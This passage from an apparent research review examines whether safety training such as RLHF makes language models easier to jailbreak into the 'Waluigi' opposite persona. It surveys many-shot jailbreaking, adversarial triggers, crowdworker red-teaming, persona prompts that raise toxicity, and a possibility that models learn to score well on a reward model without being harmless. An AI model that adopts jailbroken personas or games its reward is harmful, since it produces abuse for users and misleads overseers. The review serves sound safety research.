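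The stand-in then wrote prompts of increasing length. After each sentence, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the stand-in and the model under test, averaged over ten prompts. According to their theory, this divergence starts near log 1/α, falls by about β with each sentence and then levels off at zero. The researchers could therefore estimate α from the starting height and β from the slope.

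For the chat model on agreeableness, the starting height divided by the slope was about 3, so the theory predicts a change in behaviour after about three sentences. The researchers had the model write 32 responses after each sentence and classified them by hand. The responses turned bad close to the predicted point. Llama's default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The pretrained model's β was between 1 and 2 on both behaviours, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF "perhaps" both lowers α and raises β. Their classified responses also show the benefit of training, since after one sentence the pretrained model already gave some bad responses while the chat model gave only good ones.

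The fivefold difference is hard to attribute to RLHF, mainly because the two models' prompts were formatted differently. The pretrained model's prompts had line breaks between sentences, while the chat model's contained the markers that separate turns in its chat format. In another experiment, where they needed a model that would resist, Wolf and colleagues gave the chat model prompts with line breaks, and it continued to behave well. The chat model's steep slope therefore depends on the format as well as the training, and no result shows how much each contributes.

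The measurement also ties β to α, because both come from the same curve. A divergence that starts at 24 and reaches zero after three sentences has a slope of 8, while one that starts at 5 and also takes three sentences has a slope of less than 2. A high β may therefore mean only that training gave the model strong protection and that a few sentences removed it. One would expect this pattern if the reward gap shrank as prompts grew longer, and it doesn't require the trained model to end up worse than the pretrained one.

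The evidence covers one pair of models and two behaviours, neither of which involves dangerous instructions. Su and colleagues also mention that Llama 2's safety training included context distillation as well as RLHF. Context distillation trains a model to respond as though a protective prompt were present. Experiments that measure how often models misbehave before and after training test the conjecture more directly.

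### When a higher β would outweigh a lower α

Even if the fivefold difference is real, it doesn't settle whether RLHF shortens the sufficient prompt. That also depends on how common the bad behaviour was to begin with. Suppose that the trained model has log 1/α = 24 and β = 8, values in the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for chat models, and that its β before training was 1.6. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

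| Model | α | β | Sufficient length in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RLHF | about 4 in 100 billion | 8 | 3.5 |
| Before RLHF, bad behaviour rare | 5% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Before RLHF, break-even | 16% | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Before RLHF, bad behaviour common | 50% | 1.6 | 2.7 |

RLHF reduces the prompt length that suffices to elicit bad behaviour if the bad part had less than about 16% of the weight before training, and increases it if the bad part had more. So the same change in β can support or undermine the claim, depending on the starting model.

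A real base model could fall on either side of 16%. The small share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in web datasets suggests a low α for a model that starts without a prompt. But the base models that Yu and colleagues tested often answered HarmBench requests harmfully, so the bad part may have much more weight after a harmful request. Such a request would also change the trained model's α.

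Each of these lengths is sufficient, meaning the proof guarantees that some prompt of that length works, but a shorter one may also work. The model with the longer sufficient length could still be vulnerable to a shorter prompt than the other model is, so comparing the two lengths doesn't show which model is easier to attack.

The weight on the bad part is more informative than a single prompt length. The next table assumes that each sentence of the prompt adds exactly β.

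| Sentences in the prompt | After RLHF | Before RLHF, α = 5% | Before RLHF, α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 21% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 56% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 86% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.8% |

The trained model is safer than either version of the untrained one for up to three sentences, and far safer at two. It becomes worse than them only when all three models behave badly almost all the time, and then by no more than a few percentage points. So even with a fivefold increase in β, Wolf and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that a trained chatbot will change abruptly after a few sentences and be worse than its base model only in a small region.

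### Personas that multiply instead of adding

More recently, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) addressed opposite characters explicitly. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they claim to prove that bringing out a benevolent persona, "Luigi", induces an antagonistic one, "Waluigi".

Their model combines personas by multiplication. The probability of an outcome o, such as the next word, is

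P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^w₁ × P₂(o)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^wₙ

where each Pᵢ is one persona's distribution and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose that two personas have equal weight, and that one gives an outcome a probability of 50% while the other gives it 0.005%. A sum like the one in Wolf and colleagues would give the outcome about 25%. The product gives it 0.5%, before rescaling, so a single persona can come close to vetoing an outcome. Multiplication also suits the way that language models work. Their last step adds up scores and then exponentiates them, which turns sums of scores into products of probabilities.

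Lee and colleagues give each persona a profile, vᵢ. This is the logarithm of the persona's probability for each outcome, minus the average of that logarithm under the whole model. A positive value marks an outcome that the persona favours. If training changes the weights by small amounts Δwᵢ, the logarithm of the model's probabilities changes by approximately

Δw₁ · v₁ + Δw₂ · v₂ + … + Δwₙ · vₙ

Two personas agree if their profiles tend to have the same sign on each outcome, and oppose each other if their profiles tend to have opposite signs. The overlap between two profiles, which is the average of their product under the model, measures the agreement or opposition as a single number.

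The emergence theorem, Theorem 19, concerns a change that raises Luigi's weight by δ while the model as a whole changes by no more than a small amount c. Leaving out a small error term and rearranging the result, one gets

gains of opposing personas + losses of agreeing personas ≥ δ · ‖v_L‖² − c · ‖v_L‖

Here ‖v_L‖ is the size of Luigi's profile, and each persona's gain or loss counts in proportion to its overlap with Luigi. If c is small enough, the right-hand side is positive, so at least one term on the left must be positive too. This is because giving Luigi more weight pushes the model in Luigi's direction, so if the model hardly moves, something else must have cancelled the push.

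A stronger Waluigi is one way to cancel the effect of a stronger Luigi. Suppose that Luigi gains 0.1 in weight, its exact opposite also gains 0.1, and a neutral persona that favours all outcomes equally loses 0.2. The two gains cancel, the neutral persona's loss has no effect, and the model's output stays the same. Lee and colleagues describe this outcome.

Weakening another good persona can also offset Luigi's gain. Suppose the model contains a second benevolent persona with the same profile as Luigi. If Luigi gains 0.1 and the second persona loses 0.1, the output again stays the same, and no bad persona has gained. The theorem allows both outcomes and does not determine which one training would produce.

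Lee and colleagues try to single out Waluigi with a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and no agreeing persona loses weight. They conclude that Waluigi's weight must rise if the model changes little enough. But the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no agreeing persona loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. The special case therefore can't occur together with a small enough overall change. The general inequality still holds, and Waluigi's weight can still rise when a neutral persona loses weight, as in the first example.

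The assumption of a small overall change also fits safety training poorly, because safety training is meant to change responses to harmful requests a great deal. A fall in harmful responses from 60% to 7% is large, so the theorem doesn't require anything to offset it. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption partly by the KL penalty, which they show is roughly equivalent to a limit on the size of the change. The assumption is more reasonable for harmless prompts, where developers want the model to stay much as it was.

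A rise in a persona's weight also doesn't show that users can bring it out more easily. The theorem describes the model's next output at one fixed point in a text. In the first example, Waluigi's weight rises, but the probability of every outcome, including the harmful ones, stays the same. Showing that the model has become easier to jailbreak would require a further result about how a new prompt changes the balance between Luigi and Waluigi. Wolf and colleagues prove such a result for their mixture, but the proof relies on adding the parts together, so it doesn't carry over to a product.

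The "Waluigi shattering" theorem (Theorem 21) suggests a possible remedy. Lee and colleagues prove that, within the same limit on overall change, bringing out Waluigi on purpose and then suppressing it reduces the probability of a harmful event strictly more than reinforcing Luigi does, at least for small changes.

The proof treats the available personas as directions in which training can move the model. The largest possible reduction in the harmful event's probability is the limit on how far the model can change, multiplied by a number that measures how well those directions match the event. Bringing out the Waluigi persona adds a direction. If the existing personas give a match of 0.24 and the new direction contributes 0.18 at right angles to them, the combined match is √(0.24² + 0.18²) = 0.30. With a limit of 0.1, the largest reduction rises from 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

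The result depends on two conditions that appear in the appendix but not in the main statement. The new direction must be one that the existing personas can't already reproduce, and the new part of it must be related to the harmful event. Any direction that meets both conditions has the same effect, including a new benevolent persona that avoids the event. The theorem is about the value of having more ways to adjust a model, and an evil persona is only one example. The calculation also leaves out the effects of first bringing Waluigi out, which could use up some of the limit or cause harm before the suppression takes effect.

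Lee and colleagues call their analysis a "theoretical baseline" and don't claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to a character that a person would recognise or to any circuit inside a network. This caution is necessary because, as they also prove, one can factor any model's output distribution into any number of different personas, in many different ways. A Waluigi whose weight rises under one choice of personas may not appear at all under another.

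## Experiments comparing models before and after safety training

Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF raises β. If so, each piece of bad text in a prompt should push an RLHF-trained model further towards bad behaviour than it pushes the base model. Some researchers have tested this by filling prompts with examples of bad behaviour and measuring how quickly the model adopts it. Others have attacked models with different training and counted the harmful answers.

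### How quickly examples bring a behaviour back

A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, an ability known as in-context learning. After several questions with rude answers, for instance, it tends to answer the next question rudely. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat this as Bayesian inference about which behaviour the examples come from. For one behaviour and one alternative, their law amounts to:

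odds on the behaviour after n examples = [ ρ / (1 − ρ) ] × (p / q)^(K·n)

Here ρ is the behaviour's prior probability, before any examples. An example has probability p under the behaviour and q under the alternative. K is the learning efficiency, which sets how much one example counts relative to a full Bayesian update.

The law closely resembles Wolf and colleagues' mixture. The prior ρ corresponds to α, and K · log(p/q), the amount each example adds to the log-odds, corresponds to β. Training that made a behaviour rarer would lower ρ, and if it also made the behaviour easier to revive, it would raise K or p/q as well.

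An invented case illustrates the difference between the two outcomes. Suppose a behaviour has a prior of 20% before training and 0.1% afterwards, and each example doubles its odds. In the last column, training has also doubled the learning efficiency, so each example quadruples the odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Before training | After: lower prior | After: lower prior, doubled efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
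| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 89% | 3.1% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 51% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 99.99% | 97% | almost 100% |

If training only lowers the prior, the trained model never becomes more likely than the untrained one to show the behaviour. If training also doubles the efficiency, the trained model becomes more likely to show it after eight examples, but by then both models show it more than 98% of the time.

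Arora and colleagues first fitted the law to small versions of GPT-2 trained on strings of symbols from five random processes in equal amounts. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the mix in the training data. The researchers then trained the models to favour one process, so that the other four represented suppressed behaviours.

Small amounts of SFT changed the models' priors a great deal but had little effect on their knowledge of each process. Larger models needed more SFT before the prior shifted to the favoured process. DPO changed more than the prior. It lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct symbols from every process, including the favoured one, and with more DPO all the candidate curves fitted worse. This damage to the models' knowledge of the suppressed processes should make those processes harder to revive. The toy models also can't test Nardo's central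 idea, because none of the five processes is the opposite of another.

The researchers next compared two real models from Meta, the base Llama 3.1 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They built long prompts from harmful answers to HarmBench requests, or from answers expressing unwanted traits on three personality tests from Perez and colleagues. After each example, they recorded the probability the model gave to the next answer of the same kind. The Instruct model had lower fitted priors on these behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated weight on the bad behaviour levelled off near its maximum in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment "merely reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not its learnability".

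The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both models would eventually reach the maximum whether training had raised, lowered or preserved the effect of each example. The claim about learnability therefore depends on the fitted curves, and other curves fitted about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.164 and 0.168 for two versions of a power law. The Bayesian law was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first few points, but only in the toy models. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, and if another curve describes the models better, the division into a prior and a learning rate may have little meaning.

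Even without the law, the raw measurements show that the Instruct model generally learned better from examples than the base model did, except on HarmBench. They give no sign that training made harmful answers to dangerous requests more likely under the same prompt. Such an effect is harder to rule out in the personality tests. But if the Instruct model had simply become better at following patterns of any kind, it would also pick up bad traits faster, even without an opposite character.

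### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied how the same effect can be used to attack models. They preceded a harmful request with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with requests it should have refused. Across several tasks, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 did not give harmful responses after five examples but did so consistently after 256. On a test of malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make every model they tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, give harmful responses.

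They found that the probability of a harmful answer followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−s) + F

The left-hand side is high when a harmful answer is unlikely. C sets the starting level, s is the speed of learning from examples, and F is the floor that the curve approaches as n grows. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line with steepness s on a graph with logarithmic axes.

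Anil and colleagues then tracked these quantities while Anthropic's models went through SFT and RLHF. Both kinds of training raised C, so a harmful answer became less likely for a given number of examples. Neither reduced s, and F hardly changed. One figure caption describes C as falling, but the main text describes it as rising, and only a rise is consistent with the drop in harmful answers that the caption also reports.

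Training directly against the attack had the same limits. The researchers trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested them on prompts with up to 30. C rose again and s stayed about the same, with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

A higher C still offers protection. If F is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed to reach a given probability by 4 when s is 0.5 and by 16 when s is 0.25. But an attacker with enough room in the context window can supply those examples, and combining the attack with another kind of jailbreak reduced the number needed.

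The speed s seems to reflect a general ability to learn from examples, since models learned harmless tasks along similar curves and larger models learned faster. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This supports the shape of the curve but not the claim about how training changes it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still describes the specific mechanism as unexplained.

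Anil and colleagues also found that examples about discrimination alone didn't get Claude 2.0 to comply with requests involving deception, but examples from a wide mix of other harmful topics did. If the opposite character Nardo describes were a single character willing to do any kind of harm, a long run of discriminatory answers should have been enough to bring it out. The results fit a collection of narrower bad behaviours better.

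Anil and colleagues put a warning about jailbreaks before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, and the attack success rate on deception requests fell from 61% to 2%. At least in this case, the warning discouraged the behaviour it warned against, although Nardo argued that a stated rule suggests to the model that someone is about to break it.

### What an unchanged slope means for β

Both sets of results fit poorly with a rise in β, but for different reasons. In Arora and colleagues' law, K · log(p/q) is nearly the same quantity as β. If instruction tuning left K · log(p/q) unchanged, β did not rise, at least for the behaviours they tested.

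The slope s measures proportional change, whereas β measures the absolute amount that each sentence adds to the log-odds. If F is zero, s is 0.5, and training doubles C from 8 to 16, then going from one example to four lowers −log P from 8 to 4 before training and from 16 to 8 after it. The drop per example doubles even though s stays the same. A researcher who measured absolute drops, as Wolf and colleagues did, could therefore report a higher β for the trained model.

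The fivefold difference that Wolf and colleagues estimated may therefore be compatible with Anil and colleagues' curves, in which case it matters much less than it seems to. Two power laws with the same slope and floor but different starting levels never cross, so the model with more safety training remains less likely to give the harmful answer at every prompt length. Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope or floor that would make the curves cross.

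The studies also used different material. Wolf and colleagues compared a model's predictions with those of a badly behaved stand-in, one sentence at a time. The later studies measured the probability of an answer after whole exchanges between a user and an assistant. Safety training consists largely of such exchanges, so a chat model might respond differently to them than to a page of bare statements. For general SFT and RLHF, Anil and colleagues' earliest published curves come from partway through each stage, so they show the effect of further training but not the full change from the base model.

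Attacks that use prompts with many examples give little support to the idea that safety training makes new kinds of attack possible. They exploit in-context learning, which base models already have and safety training leaves in place. Llama 3.1's base model also responded to the examples.

### Triggers against different kinds of training

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) attacked 13 open models with adversarial triggers found by one automated search method. These triggers are much shorter than a prompt with hundreds of examples. Developers had trained six of the models for safety with RLHF or DPO. Several of the other seven had learned to refuse through SFT alone. Another language model, Llama-Guard, judged whether each response was harmful, and the researchers reported how many percentage points a trigger added to the attack success rate.

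The preference-trained models were much harder to jailbreak. Triggers that the researchers had found by attacking other models did not raise the average success rate on three of the six. Attacks aimed directly at a preference-trained model often failed too. The three triggers found by targeting Llama2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4.0 points, and two of them produced no harmful answers to the requests used in the search.

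The most useful comparison is between four models trained from the base model Llama 2 7B. Meta trained the chat version, and Meade and colleagues trained the other three with SFT. The last column is an average over five collections of harmful requests.

| Model | Training after text prediction | Harmful answers to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Meta's safety training, including RLHF | 0.0% |
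| DistilLlama2-7B | SFT on responses from Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | SFT on data with a few hundred safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | SFT on examples generated from written guidelines | 4.8% |

With plain requests, all four models looked fairly safe. When Meade and colleagues searched for triggers against each model directly, they succeeded faster and more often on the three SFT models than on the chat model. DistilLlama2-7B is the most striking case, because it had learned to copy the chat model's responses but picked up only the refusals, not the resistance to triggers. Different starting rates don't explain this gap, since both models started near zero and had almost the same room to rise.

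The triggers also worked on requests not used in the search. On the SFT models, they worked well for hate speech requests, though the search had included none. A model that refuses every hateful request in a standard test can therefore still have a general weakness that extends to hate speech.

These results go against Nardo's particular worry about RLHF. If reinforcement learning made the opposite character easier to bring out, triggers should have worked better on models trained with it than on models trained with SFT alone. The comparison doesn't show whether triggers increase harmful answers more after safety training of any kind than they do in the base model, because Meade and colleagues didn't test them on Llama 2 7B before its safety training.

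This comparison also does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Meta's chat model went through SFT and context distillation as well as RLHF, while Saferpaca-7B was trained on only a few hundred safety examples. The other preference-trained models came from different developers and used different base models and data. A cleaner experiment would start from one SFT model, add RLHF with the same safety prompts, and attack the model before and after RLHF.

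The study also used only one search method and stopped each search after 24 hours, so a low success rate might mean only that the search had failed. Later work found attacks that sometimes worked on the same model. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a different set of jailbreaks lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of safe answers from 99.8% to 86.5%. It still resisted better than the other models tested, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fell from 94.8% to 35.4%. Anil and colleagues' many-example prompts also worked on Llama 2 70B, a larger model in the same family, in the personality test. Preference training made the Llama 2 models hard to attack with optimised triggers, but not with every method.

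### Attacks by human testers

Researchers at Anthropic compared matched models before the debate about the Waluigi effect began. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to get an assistant to say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

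The researchers built four versions of the assistant at each of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- the same model conditioned on 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version that wrote 16 responses and showed the workers the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- a version trained with RLHF, using the same reward model

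The plain version is close to a base model, so this is nearer to a true before-and-after test than Meade and colleagues' experiment. By the reward model's scores, larger RLHF versions were harder to prompt into harmful responses, while the other three kinds showed no clear trend with size. RLHF also reduced the average harmfulness of the responses, although some very harmful ones remained.

The reward model's scores are a questionable measure of harmlessness here, because RLHF had trained the assistant to earn high scores from it. The assistant could have learned to score well without becoming equally harmless in people's eyes. The crowdworkers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size for any version, but those ratings are also unreliable. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

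The evidence for improvement with scale therefore depends heavily on the automatic scores. Even so, neither measure suggests that RLHF models became easier to break as they grew. Anil and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples, but they used a different attack, with hundreds of examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at learning from such examples, but a four-turn conversation gives them little to learn from.

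The experiment also shows why tests with fixed prompts can be misleading. The 14 examples of good behaviour had considerably reduced toxic output in earlier tests with such prompts, but they made no noticeable difference against live testers, who could try another approach after a refusal.

Outside the main experiment, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, a weakness that didn't appear in the crowdworkers' data. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the model's helpfulness, which RLHF had also rewarded, so the prompt may work because of something the training added. But they didn't report trying the same requests on the plain model, which might have played the part just as readily.

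### More safety training on the same model

Later experiments started from the same model and added new safety training to test whether it could make attacks succeed less often without creating larger weaknesses elsewhere.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports the largest change. Its main method trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it would to the undisguised version. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this lowered the attack success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often lowered attack success by as much or more across the models in the study, but it reduced helpfulness more. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash noticeably less likely to follow harmless instructions.

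With a success rate of 2.9%, the attack could raise the rate of harmful answers by at most 2.9 percentage points over plain requests. In this test, training therefore reduced both the amount of harmful output and the largest possible rise under attack. However, the starting model was already safety-trained, and the training used disguised requests much like those in the test. The result shows that developers can fix known weaknesses, but they may not have found all of them.

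*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) isolates the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to draft an answer and check it for safety before responding, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning. Across plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, the average safety score rose from 0.905 after SFT to 0.993 after reinforcement learning, so the unsafe share of responses fell from about 9.5% to 0.7%.

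Llama-Guard produced those scores and had also supplied the reward during training, which could have inflated the second one. Two other evaluators gave the final model 0.983 and 0.996. The experiment is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make a model easier to jailbreak, because it added reinforcement learning to an SFT model that had learned the same way of checking answers. The comparison doesn't cover attacks outside the seven or harmful answers a base model would have given.

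Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its o-series models, is also based on checking answers against safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model OpenAI's safety rules and has it write out its reasoning and an answer to each prompt. Next, it removes the rules from the prompts and uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to reason about the rules from memory. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

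This method indirectly tests Nardo's argument from description length. If describing a good character in detail makes its opposite easier to specify, a model that has memorised a long list of rules should be especially easy to turn into the opposite character. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 differed from all of them in much more than its safety training. The helpful-only model from the first stage would have been a much better comparison.

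Reasoning alone doesn't protect a model. In the 2026 study of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers to 75.6% of harmful requests under attack in its ordinary mode, but only 52.0% when it reasoned first. On plain requests, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.0% and 97.3%. Any benefit of deliberative alignment therefore probably comes from what the model learns to reason about rather than from reasoning more.

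### Where the remaining weaknesses come from

The success rate of attacks on a trained model doesn't show whether training created a weakness or failed to remove one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compared models before and after training to look for the source. The study used seven reasoning models of various sizes as teachers and trained six student models to reason about safety rules as the teachers did.

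The student models had learned safe behaviour but didn't use it reliably. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on the first try produced safe ones more than half the time.

Pathmanathan and Huang also found that the trained model stayed closer to the starting model on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, measured at each token, was lower on average, and their internal states were more alike. The researchers then used this difference to filter responses, keeping the one out of eight on which the trained model's internal state was least like the starting model's. This reduced attack success by between 28% and 35% on average across three tests, whereas picking a response at random changed it very little. A similar benefit remained after reinforcement learning.

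This pattern fits the argument of Su and colleagues, who attribute the harmful responses that survive training to the influence of the starting model. It gives less support to the idea that training creates a new harmful character, which would have no obvious reason to resemble the starting model. However, the training taught the models to write refusals with explicit reasoning about safety, so safe responses would differ from the starting model's under almost any theory. The starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that a weakness came from text prediction.

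Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 small base models, three for each of 25 training datasets. The three models in each group were trained on the same data in separate runs. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training, SFT followed by DPO, in two versions that differed only in the order of the examples. They then tested the 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, with 20 responses to each.

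For every pair of models, a correlation measured how closely the prompts that got past one model's refusals matched those that got past the other's. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked depended heavily on the base model, even though every model had learned to refuse from the same examples. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the training data. Replacing the safety examples in SFT for one of the 25 datasets barely changed the difference between shared and separate runs.

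Safety training may still create weaknesses. Models built on different base models agreed fairly well, at 0.779. Some of that agreement may come from weaknesses that their shared safety training gave them all, and some from prompts that work against almost any model. Safety training could also interact with small differences between base models and produce a different weakness in each.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about comparing single models. When Chang and colleagues picked one model to represent each dataset, they got the order of two datasets' average vulnerability wrong 23.4% of the time. Arora and colleagues compared one base model with one trained version, and most of the preference-trained models in Meade and colleagues' study had different base models from the SFT models. Some of the differences in those studies could come from chance events during text-prediction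 training. The four Llama 2 7B models avoid this problem because they share a base model.

Chang and colleagues' models had only about a billion parameters, and none of them went through the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. The study mainly measured whether models refused, not whether their answers were harmful. The automatic judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this reduced the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Most importantly for the claim about safety training, the researchers didn't run the jailbreaks on the 75 base models before training them to refuse. Doing so would show whether the same prompts already produced harmful answers, and how much safety training changed the rate for each prompt.

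## Experiments with assigned characters

Many jailbreaks ask a chatbot to play a character. If Nardo is right, a model trained to be good should turn into its opposite more readily than into other characters, and more readily than it would have without the training. Lee and colleagues call the Waluigi effect an "empirical phenomenon", often produced by steering a model with prompts or role-play. But a successful role-play prompt shows only that the trained model can play the character. To show that training made the character easier to elicit, an experiment has to compare it with other characters, and compare the trained model with one that lacks the training.

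### Playing bad people

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play 90 characters in March 2023, the month of Nardo's post. They used the developer setting for standing instructions to tell it to speak exactly like each character, then asked it to comment on more than 100 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. Most of the requests invited a negative comment. An automatic classifier scored the responses for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five scores for each combination of character and subject. They also estimated how often ChatGPT would comply with a request for a toxic comment.

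| Assigned character | Average toxicity | Chance of responding to a toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

A few words were enough to make ChatGPT abusive, which fits Nardo's prediction. But toxicity varied by degrees between characters, even within the same group. Among male politicians, it ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. When the researchers had an earlier OpenAI model estimate how likely each character was to be "bad", the correlation between its estimates and toxicity was 0.7. A model that follows instructions to imitate people would produce this pattern even if there were no special link between the good assistant and its opposite.

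The scores also measure harm, not how well ChatGPT played the part. It may imitate a mild businessperson as well as a vicious dictator, so the table can't show which character was easiest to bring out. The effect also depended on the task. When ChatGPT continued openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection, playing dictators raised its average toxicity only from 0.09 to 0.16, while playing "a bad person" raised it to 0.42. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that RLHF is brittle. Their results support that conclusion for ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, but without a base model for comparison, they can't show that RLHF made the toxic characters easier to bring out.

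*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading chatbots act. They were given scenes from novels and asked to play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model deducted points from a starting score of 5 for speech, thoughts or actions that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

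Villains were slightly harder for models to play than merely selfish characters, which counts against the idea that a good character's exact opposite is especially easy to reach. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they didn't test base models either, so villains may be harder for any model to write. Villains also made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection.

The more detailed results don't clearly point to safety training as the cause. Claude models, which Yi and colleagues single out as strongly safety-trained, came 10th and 16th in a ranking of 18 chatbots and reasoning modes, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max came last. The average deduction was also larger for loyal heroes (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), so moral badness alone doesn't explain which traits are hard to play.

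The two studies are compatible, because a model can play a villain badly and still produce toxic text. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In a scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, which might satisfy a user who wanted abusive text. However, deceit and hypocrisy were among the villain traits with the largest score deductions, and Nardo's waluigi is a deceitful character.

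### Whether training strengthens every character

Training might make a model easier to prompt into playing harmful characters because it makes the model easier to prompt into playing any character. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared base models of seven to nine billion parameters with their trained versions, in seven pairs, two of which had the same base model. Each prompt described a person in a short statement, posed a question and offered two answers. The researchers then changed one attribute of the person, such as whether they had a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how far the log-odds between the two answers moved, which they call a persona effect.

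The experiments covered 57 attributes, from age and occupation to sleep quality and religious belief. On average, persona effects after training were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as before, depending on the model. In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) strengthened the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type. The effects of gender shrank in all three question types. Across the models, training generally changed the strength of the effects but not their direction.

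DPO changed the persona effects more evenly than SFT did. At each stage of OLMo-3's training, Zhou and colleagues compared the prediction that training multiplied every persona effect by the same number with the prediction that it changed nothing. The single multiplier reduced the squared error by only about 3% at the SFT stage but by 73% at the DPO stage. DPO made OLMo-3's effects about 1.8 times as strong overall.

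Evidence for the Waluigi effect would therefore have to show that training increases the effect of a villain prompt by a larger factor than it does for other characters. Suppose that a villain prompt moves the log-odds of a harmful answer by 1 in a base model and by 2 after training. If the effect of every other character also doubled, the increase isn't evidence for Nardo's special link to the opposite character. Zhou and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a villain's effect grows by more than the shared factor, because the attributes describe ordinary people and the model could only choose between two given answers.

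### Harmful fine-tuning and broad hostility

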